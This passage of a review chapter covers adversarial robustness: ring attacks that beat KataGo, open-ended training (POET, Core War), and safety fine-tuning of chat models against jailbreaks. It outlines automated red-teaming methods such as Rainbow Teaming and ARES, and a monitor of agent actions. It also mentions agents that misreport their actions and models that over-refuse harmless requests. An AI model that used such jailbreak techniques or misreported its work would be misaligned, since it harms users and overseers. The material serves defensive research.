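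2. The attacker then trained against the repaired defender until it won most games at a chosen level of search or ran out of its compute budget.

After nine rounds, the defender beat every attacker it had trained against, though it still lost a few percent of games to opponents that play very weak Go. The training also made it somewhat weaker in general. It remained clearly superhuman, but the June 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 search steps.

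The team then tested the final defender against three attackers it had never played. The first came from a ninth round of the same series. The second, the atari attacker, started from the early version that hadn't learned the ring attack, and it never played the intermediate defenders. It leaves many of its own stones "in atari," meaning the opponent can capture them on the next move. The third, the stalling attacker, started from the original ring attacker and learned to pass on its first few turns.

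| Attacker | Search steps a move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

At 512 search steps, the defence failed against both independently trained attackers, which used 600 steps themselves. Their extra search does not fully explain the wins, because the atari attacker, with its search turned off, still won 13% of games against a program far stronger than any human.

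The defence did much better at 4,096 search steps. The atari attacker's win rate levelled off at 4%, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against the unrepaired network with the same amount of search. But heavy search didn't make the defender safe. The ninth attacker, which had used about five times as much compute as the atari attacker, still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues found it hard to predict which attacks would survive heavy search. The original ring attacker had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search, so a plateau in training doesn't prove that a defender is secure.

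All nine rounds produced ring attacks. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it, which was very large in round two and a small diamond in round nine. These differences are minor to a human player, and someone who knows how to beat one of the attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The procedure had little chance of finding another kind of attack because each attacker started from the previous one. But the atari attacker started without the ring strategy and still learned it, so rings were evidently still an easy weakness to find after nine rounds of repairs.

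The team also doubted that the defender learned much in some rounds, because the attackers were weak. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, and the team had to stop training several attackers early. Those from rounds five, six and eight had played only against defenders using at most 32 search steps and did poorly against stronger play.

### A different kind of network

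Wu's account of the flaw suggests that the network's design might cause it. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points and so processes a large group step by step. A transformer, the design behind language models, can directly combine information from any parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to play Go. It won two of three games against professionals, but a ring attacker adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 search steps.

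The team also tested the transformer on an 11 by 11 board, using a ring position in which Black was winning. At 512 search steps, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was about right. The program evaluated the original position correctly at 2,048 steps, so more search could make up for the network's error, at least on a small board.

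Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may make a Go network somewhat harder to attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two kinds of layer and trained the network on human games. On 24 games from the original ring attacker, the mixed network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. Those games are a fixed set of known attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the network would resist adapted ones. KataGo's ring practice had cut the original attacker's success rate to 0% without stopping the adapted attackers.

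### Why the repairs didn't carry over

The ring and gift attacks exposed different failures. KataGo's training didn't cover the gift attack because nobody had named the category it belonged to. Rings were a known category, and KataGo trained on them for well over a year, but it didn't learn a rule that held for all of them. The evidence for the failure on rings is stronger, because ring attacks kept succeeding even when KataGo searched heavily, and they succeeded against all three defences.

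A new-example test that uses random examples can make a named category, such as rings, look much safer than it is. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its old problem positions correctly. It can still lose 75% of its games to an attacker, because the attacker chooses where to play. If KataGo misjudged only 1 ring in 100, it would score 99% on a test of randomly chosen rings, but an attacker that could steer games towards the remaining 1% might win most of them.

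Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be part of the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of judging positions is unlikely to explore unusual ones, and both sides can share a mistake indefinitely. Getting stronger through ordinary training doesn't seem to correct such mistakes. As the team's transformer and a convolutional program trained for comparison grew stronger, they also became more vulnerable to the original ring attacker.

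Researchers disagree about whether more practice of the same kind could fix the remaining weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. That would require faster ways to find varied attacks, since finding them was the computationally demanding part. They also suggest training methods that keep a varied population of opponents, or defences that update while an attacker is still learning. Wu is more doubtful about adding examples. Rings can differ in their number of liberties, in how many of those they share with the enemy, in the size of their eyes (enclosed empty points) and in how many other groups are involved. These factors combine in so many ways that he expects training always to miss some combinations. He notes that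 people can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to learn it only from examples of nearly every variation.

Neither defence tested what extensive training against the attacks could achieve. Wu devoted less than 1% of KataGo's games to rings. The nine rounds of repairs used a much larger share of games for this training, but only 282 GPU-days of compute, about 1% of what the June 2022 network took to train. The newly trained attackers also had an advantage, because they could query a frozen opponent without limit.

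The results also come from only one game, Go. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to be harder to defend, because Go's rules limit what an attacker can do and Go programs are far better than people. But Go may be harder to defend in one respect, since a Go network learns only from games and can't be told what is special about a ring of stones.

### KataGo since 2024

The KataGo training site announced a new, larger network in April 2026. Judging by the data counts in the networks' names, it was trained on over a third more data than the May 2024 version. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released transformer networks that play more strongly at about the same speed.

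In his interview with Go Magic, Wu called the ring problem "still unsolved" as a matter of fundamental research. The training site's announcements up to April 2026 cover stronger networks and faster software but no tests against ring attackers, and the May 2024 network seems to be the latest one publicly tested against a newly trained attacker. The newer networks may have fewer blind spots because they have trained more on rings. Their greater strength is little evidence of that, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to an attacker that amateurs can beat.

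## Open-ended training that invents new kinds of challenge

KataGo practised on ring and gift positions only after trained attackers or human players had found them. The generators behind the mazes and robot terrains produced challenges without such help, but only from a fixed space of possible levels. A generator that could invent new kinds of challenge might prepare a model for threats nobody had listed. Researchers call this ability open-endedness, and several teams have built training systems that aim for it.

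### A definition

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict it. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as levels, programs or trained agents, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error on artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The series is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later artifact $T'$ that the same observer would predict even less well:

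$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The series is learnable if a longer history always makes an artifact easier to predict, so that whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system meets both conditions. A television showing random static fails the first, because the observer soon learns its statistics and nothing new follows. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help to predict the next one. ("Learnable" here describes an observer's predictions, whereas the learnability score $p(1-p)$ describes an agent's success rate on a level.)

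A fixed list of levels can't stay novel forever. If a generator can make only a million different levels, then for an observer who has seen the first $t$ of them, one of the levels still to come is the hardest to predict, and no later level can be harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling some systems open-ended only up to a time limit.

### Paired terrains and walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A walker senses the ground ahead with ten range finders. It earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. POET starts with one flat terrain and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps.

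1. Each walker trains on its own terrain.
2. When a walker scores at least 200, POET can make new terrains by randomly changing the parameters of that walker's terrain. Each new terrain gets a copy of the walker.
3. POET discards a new terrain if the copy scores below 50, which means it is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to those least like earlier terrains.
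4. At regular intervals, POET tries every walker on all the other terrains, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a newcomer beats the terrain's current walker, a copy of the newcomer replaces it.

POET keeps 20 terrains active, and each further addition pushes out the oldest.

The fourth step, transfer, can correct a walker's bad habit. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground on its knees. POET then added small stumps to a copy of the terrain, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET moved this standing walker back to the flat terrain, where it went on to score 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. With transfer switched off, POET never solved a terrain in the hardest class, where stumps, gaps and roughness all exceed those of the standard benchmark course.

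The team also tried to solve POET's terrains in simpler ways. Walkers trained directly on five of them never scored above 40, and a solution required 230. They typically stopped in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. A conventional curriculum, given as much training as POET, raised the obstacles step by step towards each target. It often solved the easiest class of target but fell well short on the harder ones.

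This comparison favours POET, because every target was a terrain that POET had already invented and solved. It shows that training along many branching paths can solve terrains that a single path misses, but it isn't evidence that POET could solve a terrain chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. POET also produces a collection of specialists rather than one robust walker, so even if a terrain came up in training, at best some walker in the collection can cross it.

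All this variety came from eight numbers, which set the minimum and maximum stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The comparison with the conventional curriculum used only five of them because it left out stairs. POET could make a gap wider, but it could not add a new type of obstacle.

### A richer way to describe terrain

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the eight numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes adjust the network's weights and add nodes and connections, so gentle slopes gradually become jagged ground. In principle, a large enough network can produce any ground profile.

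The new description required a new test of novelty. The original system compared terrains by their obstacle parameters, which the networks don't have. The team's solution was to compare terrains by how they rank the walkers. Enhanced POET runs all current and past walkers on a terrain, limits extreme scores, and converts the ranks to numbers between -0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three walkers get 0.5, 0 and -0.5 on flat ground, and stumps reverse the order. The distance between the two terrains is then

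$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41.$$

A hilly terrain that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. A terrain's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. On the original obstacle courses, this general measure produced the same diversity as the hand-designed one but needed 82% more computation.

The team also tightened the rule for transfer. In the original system, about half of all replacement attempts succeeded, which suggested that many newcomers had won by luck. The stricter rule cut the rate to 22%, and the system reached the same results with a fifth less computation.

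Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new terrains that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers trained so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, as the possible variations in the obstacle parameters ran out. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly in the second half. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Enhanced POET changed both the terrain description and the algorithm, but only the original's limited description readily explains why progress stalled there.

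A rising count means the system keeps finding new challenges of the kind it can make, but it is little evidence about other kinds. The network returns one height for each position, so it can't produce an overhang, and it can't represent ice or a moving platform. The team expects the count to flatten eventually because the world of obstacle courses is so simple.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a single agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, objects, a goal and rules. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can adapt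 during use without further training. The 2021 survey of generalisation had listed such adaptation as one way to cope with unfamiliar kinds of level.

The team compared three ways of choosing training tasks from a large pool prepared in advance:

- Uniform sampling drew tasks at random.
- A filter compared the agent's scores on each task with those of a policy that did nothing, and kept the task only if the scores met set conditions.
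- Prioritised replay, adapted from the maze experiments, stored the tasks with the highest estimated regret on the agent's last attempt.

Both targeted methods strongly outperformed uniform sampling, including at equal compute. Replay did best, especially when the agent had many attempts at each task. The team trained one agent per method because it had seen little variation between repeated runs.

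Agents also did better when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, particularly on the tasks where they did worst, and the larger of two models benefited more. This is compatible with the earlier result from mazes with blocked doors, where replay on a small set of levels beat uniform sampling from a vast one. A curriculum can use a large pool of tasks that uniform sampling mostly wastes.

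Bauer and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution. Given more attempts, it improved on over 80% of them. They also wrote 30 single-player and 28 two-player tasks by hand. On the single-player tasks, the agent improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players did. The hand-written tasks are a harder test of generalisation than the generated ones, but they take place in the same simulated world.

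A task can be possible in training and still get almost no practice. For example, the agent failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in this world. Even the pool of 25 billion tasks contains fewer than one in $10^{29}$ of the possible tasks, so anything that rarely comes up in random sampling may be missing from the pool or get very little practice.

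### A language model that writes levels

A generator can also write levels as computer programs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) does this for the survival game Craftax, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights its way down through underground floors. Curricula for Craftax usually choose among random seeds, which determine only the layout of each floor. A program can also change the player's starting equipment, the strength of monsters and the conditions for reaching the next floor.

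The training loop works as follows.

1. The system picks a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, it mostly fails. It favours levels with high learnability.
2. A language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates, both there and in the ordinary game. It then describes a new level in words.
3. The language model turns the description into Python code, and the system discards code that doesn't run.
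4. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the training.

One early level provided a workstation and materials for making iron armour. When the agent could make the armour reliably, the language model wrote a version without the workstation and materials. Later levels added more monsters or sent the agent down to the next floor.

Mitsides and colleagues tested each method on 1,024 new worlds of the ordinary game. The table shows the average scores for their full method, weakened versions of it, and training without a curriculum.

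| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Stored levels picked at random as starting points | 46.4 |
| Smaller language model, 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 44.4 |
| Language model chooses only the goal of each level | 42.8 |
| No curriculum | 41.6 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.1 |

None of the established curricula, which could choose only among random seeds, beat training with no curriculum. A language model that wrote new levels without information about the agent didn't help either. When it had that information but could change only the goal, the gain was small. Most of the improvement required both information about the agent and the freedom to change the level.

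The full method's advantage was largest late in the game. Its agent defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of attempts and a gnome archer in 11%, while agents trained with the other established methods never defeated either. Picking the starting levels at random lowered both rates below 1% but reduced the average score only slightly.

The agent had played this game throughout its training, so these gains come from a new-example test. They show that invented levels can help an agent master a known game, but not that such levels prepare it for an unlisted kind of challenge. The comparison gave all methods the same number of game steps but did not count the computation the language model used to write levels.

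### Programs that fight earlier winners

Challenges can also come from opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs are written in a simple language called Redcode, share 8,000 memory cells and take turns running one instruction each. Each program is meant to crash its opponents while it keeps running. It can overwrite instructions that an opponent is about to run, copy itself around the memory or scan for opponents.

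The language model writes and edits programs. To preserve variety, the system sorts them into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, then keeps the best fighter in each square. Rainbow Teaming, a method for attacking chat models, uses a similar grid.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs. Individually, they beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because each was specialized for the opponent it evolved against.

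The team then let the list of opponents grow. Each of 96 runs started with one human-written program. The system evolved a second program to beat it, then a third to fight the first two together, and so on. After each round, the team tested the new winner against 317 human-written programs, at most one of which had appeared in that run. On average, the share that the winners beat or tied with rose steadily. One program beat 254 of the 317 and tied with another 14, but it isn't typical, because the team picked it as a strong example.

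Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* web page reports that the method produced more robust programs without training on the human-written test set. The language model's instructions did include a few classic human-written programs, and it may have seen others in its original training. But the programs it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

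This is better evidence of general skill than a test on more levels from the same generator, because people wrote the test programs independently. But those people hadn't designed their programs to beat the evolved ones. KataGo also did well against ordinary opponents but lost to attackers trained specifically against it. The evolved programs had weaknesses too, since the team found groups of three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Training against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one cut these cycles by 77%.

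As the rounds went on, winners from different runs behaved more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as convergence towards a general-purpose strategy. The trend also suggests that starting another run would add less and less variety to the pool of opponents.

### How far the boundary moves

Each system widened the range of challenges while leaving other parts of its world fixed.

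| System | What the generator could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | sizes and number of listed obstacles | physics, reward, types of obstacle |
| Enhanced POET | the shape of the ground | physics, reward, one height per position |
| Adaptive Agent | landscapes, objects, goals and rules | physics, the task pool, the language for goals and rules |
| Dreaming in Code | starting conditions, goals and some game rules | the game engine, the achievements that goals combine, the language model |
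| Digital Red Queen | opponents | Redcode, the simulated computer, the scoring rule, the language model |

The argument for open-ended search is that nobody can list the useful intermediate challenges in advance. Wang and colleagues draw a comparison with the microwave oven, which came from radar research, not attempts to heat food. On a smaller scale, the walker learned to stand on stumpy ground and then improved on flat ground. If useful practice often comes from unexpected places, a process that collects many different challenges should find more of it than a designer with a list. The experiments partly support this, because agents learned more when they had a wider range of tasks or more freedom to change levels.

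The objection to open-ended training is that the range of challenges it can invent, though wider, is still limited. Hughes and colleagues favour open-ended search, but they expect POET to stall once its walkers can cross every terrain its parameters allow. They also report that the novelty of the Adaptive Agent, which several of them helped to build, began to level off after about a month of training because the task space and the agent's network were too limited. The worst case measured over a list of threats, however long, is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

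The objection changes when the generator writes general-purpose code. Python can express any computation, so a generator that could write a whole world in it could describe almost anything, and the limit would be which programs it actually writes. Nearly all possible programs are useless as training, and Hughes and colleagues warn that an unguided search can get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins. They suggest using language models to guide the search, since these models have learned human ideas of what is interesting from their training text. Mitsides and colleagues describe an earlier system, OMNI, that selects tasks this way.

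Training gives no practice against a kind of attack that the language model judges uninteresting or never proposes. A reader can see from POET's eight numbers that it will never make ice, but there is no similar list showing what a language model will leave out.

The requirement that challenges be learnable also limits coverage. POET discards a new terrain if the walker copied to it scores below 50, however novel the terrain is. Walkers get no practice on such a terrain until easier ones have brought a walker close to crossing it, but an attacker can present a model with an equally hard challenge before it has had any comparable practice.

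## Chat models tuned on the prompts they fail most often

Developers of chat models can often train on cases so hard that POET would have to discard them, because they know the model should refuse a harmful request, however often it gives in. They can also find many hard cases in public collections of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised with a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a false pretext.

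But training a model on its worst failures can increase over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, often because they look like attacks. This increase has to be weighed against any gain in safety.

### Scoring prompts by the model's own answers

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the prompts a model fails most often are better training material than randomly selected ones. They used two openly available Llama 3 chat models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, that had already been through safety training. They prepared the material in four steps.

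1. Draw 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and have the model answer each one 64 times.
2. Have three judge models label every answer, and count it as harmful if at least two of them say so.
3. Score each prompt by its share of harmful answers. A prompt with 16 harmful answers out of 64 scores 0.25.
4. Keep the prompts that score above 0 and below 1. Pair each with one of the model's own harmless answers, picked at random, as the answer to learn.

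The larger model gave a harmful answer in all 64 attempts on only 5 of the 5,000 prompts. The team dropped these prompts because they had no harmless answer to copy. Dropping them hardly affects the experiment, but they are the prompts an attacker would most like to find. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write a safe answer to each such prompt, and the target model could then rephrase it.

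The team also left out 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful answer. Some may still be dangerous, because an attacker can try a prompt more than 64 times. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 53% chance ($0.99^{64}$) of failing 64 times in a row.

That left 2,388 prompts. The team trained one copy of the model on the half with the highest scores and another on a random half. When a prompt appeared in both halves, both copies trained on the same answer.

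The "hardest" half differed from the random half less than one might expect. Most jailbreaks in the pool rarely worked, so the "hardest" half included prompts with scores as low as about 0.09, or 6 harmful answers in 64. A random half also contains about half of the hardest prompts, so the two copies shared roughly 600 of their 1,194 prompts. Selecting by learnability instead of harm score would have picked nearly the same prompts, leaving out only those that succeed more than about nine times in ten. The team scored the prompts only once, before training, so this was one round of the usual loop.

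### The hardest half against a random half

Training on jailbreaks alone made both copies very hard to attack, but they also refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The team then repeated the training with one harmless look-alike after every jailbreak. A look-alike has the same role-play or hypothetical framing but asks for something innocent, and the model learned to answer it. The table gives percentages for the larger model. The test's look-alikes came from WildJailbreak and another collection, WildGuardMix.

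| Training | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Look-alikes refused (WildJailbreak) | Look-alikes refused (WildGuardMix) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, with look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half, with look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

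Without look-alikes, hard selection led by only 1 percentage point. On the smaller model it had no advantage: 1.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.9% for the random half. Both kinds of training had brought the rate so close to zero that selection could make little difference.

With look-alikes, hard selection cut the remaining attacks by about a third on the larger model and by half on the smaller one, from 6.8% to 3.4%. It also made both models refuse more look-alikes. The smaller model refused 66% and 73% of them after training on the hardest half, compared with 52% and 55% after a random half.

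A rough calculation suggests that hard selection made the model better at telling attacks from harmless requests, not just more inclined to refuse. Suppose a developer sent 58% of requests to the model trained on random jailbreaks alone and the rest to the one trained on random jailbreaks with look-alikes. Attacks would succeed 5.1% of the time, as with hard selection, but the pair would refuse 58% and 60% of the look-alikes, compared with 49% and 51% under hard selection. A different ratio of look-alikes to random jailbreaks might have done as well as hard selection, but the team tried only one to one and trained each version only once.

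Gupta and colleagues suggest that training only on the hardest jailbreaks may cause the extra refusals by pushing the model to refuse anything with a similar form, while the milder jailbreaks in the random half may teach it finer distinctions. Further training of any kind explains only a small part of the problem. Training the larger model on ordinary harmless prompts raised its refusal of look-alikes by 8 to 10 points, compared with about 60 points for training on the hardest jailbreaks alone.

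### How far the tests were from the training pool

The training pool and the attacks in the table both came from WildJailbreak, so the main test measured performance on new examples similar to the training material.

WildGuardMix is a separate collection of disguised prompts, though many of the same researchers assembled it. The training helped much less there. Before training, 3.2% of its attacks succeeded against the larger model. With look-alikes, the rate fell to 2.9% after training on the hardest half but rose to 4.4% after training on a random half. Training on harmless prompts seems to have weakened some of the model's earlier safety training, since an equal amount of training on ordinary prompts alone raised the rate to 5.0%. The smaller model improved in both cases, from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and to 3.8% with a random half.

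A third collection, ClearHarm, consists of plainly harmful requests. Only 1.1% of these worked on the larger model to begin with, so there was little to improve.

The team did not test the models against a very different kind of attack, such as a string of characters that a program has optimised to confuse the model, or train a new attacker against the finished models. The experiment supports using hard selection to train models against a familiar kind of attack, but it does not show whether that training also helps against other kinds.

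### Rainbow Teaming's grid

Gupta and colleagues could select only from prompts that already existed. An earlier method, from Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, wrote new ones to fill a grid. The grid had ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role-play or misspelling. Each of the 100 squares held the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeated these steps:

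1. Pick a stored prompt and a different square to fill, favouring squares where attacks are still weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new square's risk category and then its style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Give the new prompt to the target model, and have a judge model compare the answer with the one that the square's current prompt drew out.
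5. Keep whichever prompt drew out the more harmful answer.

The first step favours squares where the target model still looks strong, which is the opposite of what a weakness-driven curriculum does. This helps the search cover the whole list of categories but can't add to it, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set the categories in advance.

A full grid doesn't guarantee variety either. Without the third step, 99% of the prompts worked, but they were much more alike because the search reused a few effective prompts in many squares. This is a form of mode collapse, in which a generator keeps repeating patterns that already work. With the step, about 92% of the prompts worked against Llama 2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and they were far more varied.

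The team then ran the search 15 times, trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the resulting grids, and tested it on the 300 from the other three. The success rate of those held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%.

After 2,000 rounds of a second search, this time against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. All of these successful attacks belonged to named categories, because the search had used the same categories as before. The retrained model had looked almost invulnerable on the 300 held-out prompts because the first search had adapted those prompts to the old model. Similarly, KataGo's ring practice stopped the original attacker but not adapted ones.

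The training still cut the success of an adapted search by more than half. The success rate of an attack that works on one harmful request at a time, and that had supplied no training data, also fell from 14% to 0%. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of search and training to help further. Their general tests showed little loss of ability, and a helpfulness score fell only from 0.518 to 0.513. Those tests did not measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which were the main drawback in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

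### Directing practice towards parts of a list

The training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts gave every square equal weight. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tested a search that favours the items that expose the most failures. An attacking model builds each prompt from a topic, a false identity, a goal and a tactic, all drawn from a taxonomy. When an attack works, the system multiplies the weight of the items used by up to 1.4, with a cap on the weight of any one item. It also raises the weight of related items, making the search more likely to try them.

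The team compared this adaptive sampling with uniform sampling. It used the resulting attacks to repair a small chat model and the reward model, which scores the chat model's answers during training. The repaired chat model gave safe answers to 97% of the prompts in one outside benchmark after adaptive sampling and 91% after uniform sampling. On another, the figures were 95% and 88%. This is good evidence that targeting items within a list can improve results on harmful requests from other collections. The reported comparison doesn't include refusal rates for harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model also refused more of them, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

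A separate comparison shows how much the result depends on training data that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. Without them, safe answers on the first benchmark rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%.

In a second round of attacks, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with Rainbow Teaming's 39%, which is the share of squares with a working attack after thousands of attempts to improve the attacks. Liang and colleagues state that the method's coverage depends on its taxonomy. They did not design it to resist optimised strings of characters, and they expect weaker coverage of long conversations and attacks that use images.

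*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directs training towards gaps in a taxonomy of safety violations as well as towards failures. It trains a monitor model that reads each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The taxonomy classifies each violation by the safety rule the agent broke (12 categories), the agent's error (10), the harm (10) and the source of the pressure to misbehave (8).

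The team added 512 invented records of agents behaving unsafely to its existing training data. It aimed 328 of them at categories where the monitor made mistakes and 184 at categories with too few examples. This shifted the training data towards rare categories. The share of unsafe records in which an agent misreported what had happened grew 7.9 times, and the share in which the pressure came from the agent's stored memory grew 2.7 times. The data still had almost no examples of environmental harm or of violations caused by a faulty policy, although both were on the list.

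Each unsafe record had a harmless twin that matched it up to the violation and then differed in a single detail, such as who received a file. The twins discourage false alarms, just as look-alikes discourage over-refusal. With the added pairs, the monitor missed fewer violations and interrupted less harmless work. But the team compared this training with leaving the pairs out, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing rare categories and how much came from having more data.

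Training on violations alone can increase false alarms. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the monitor extra feedback only on violations, and the share of harmless tasks it did not flag fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. After they added rules drawn from the monitor's false alarms, the share rose to 80.0%.

StepSafe was tested mainly on five existing benchmarks of agent behaviour. These weren't built from the taxonomy, so some of their violations may fit it poorly. The main results give one score per benchmark and don't separate violations that fit the taxonomy from those that don't, so a monitor could improve on all five by getting better only at the violations the taxonomy lists.

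### Starting with easy examples

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested their models more widely, with five kinds of attack absent from training. Their curriculum starts with easy examples rather than the model's worst failures.

Each training example contains a harmful prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe one, and the model learns to prefer the safe answer. The team measured difficulty by having the untrained model answer the prompt. If its answer resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one, the example counted as easy. The team sorted about 7,400 examples this way and split them into three stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, training began with the easiest examples and gradually added harder ones.

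The comparison used the same examples in random order, for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. All methods but one had the same number of training steps. The team started from versions of the models whose safety training had already been removed. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three outside benchmarks.

| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random order | 23.5% |
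| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| One stage that gradually admits harder examples | 13.9% |
| Three stages that each gradually admit harder examples | 9.9% |

The fourth method changes more than the order. After a fraction $t$ of the training, it draws uniformly from roughly the easiest $\sqrt{t}$ of the examples. Let $d$ be an example's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Training first admits the example at $t = d^2$, so its expected amount of practice, relative to an equal share, is about

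$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1 - d).$$

The easiest examples get about twice the average practice and the hardest get almost none. The full method applies the same rule within each stage, so each third of the data gets equal time, but the hardest examples in each third get little.

Heavy practice on easy examples therefore worked better than equal practice on all examples. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, because no version here favoured the hardest examples, and their models already had safety training. But it shows that training can improve on random practice without concentrating on failures. The staged methods also changed how far a model could move from its starting point, which may explain part of their gain.

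Categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the benchmarks' test prompts. Harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in these rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. The relative reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%, although Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain, in absolute terms, was largest where training data was thinnest. Training carried over to rare categories about as well as to common ones, which is encouraging, but nearly all of the rare categories had at least some training examples.

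The five attacks are a stricter test. Two used material the team had prepared in advance, and their average success rate fell from about 35% with random order to 16% with the full method. The curriculum helped less against the other three, which adapted to each finished model, for example by having another model rewrite a refused request. Their success rate fell from about 39% to 24%.

Over-refusal stayed between 0 and 2% on a standard test of harmless questions that resemble unsafe requests. The test does not include the long role-play prompts that Gupta and colleagues had so much trouble with. The gains also varied by model. With a larger set of training examples, harmful answers fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for one model but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for another.

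### An attacker that learns between rounds

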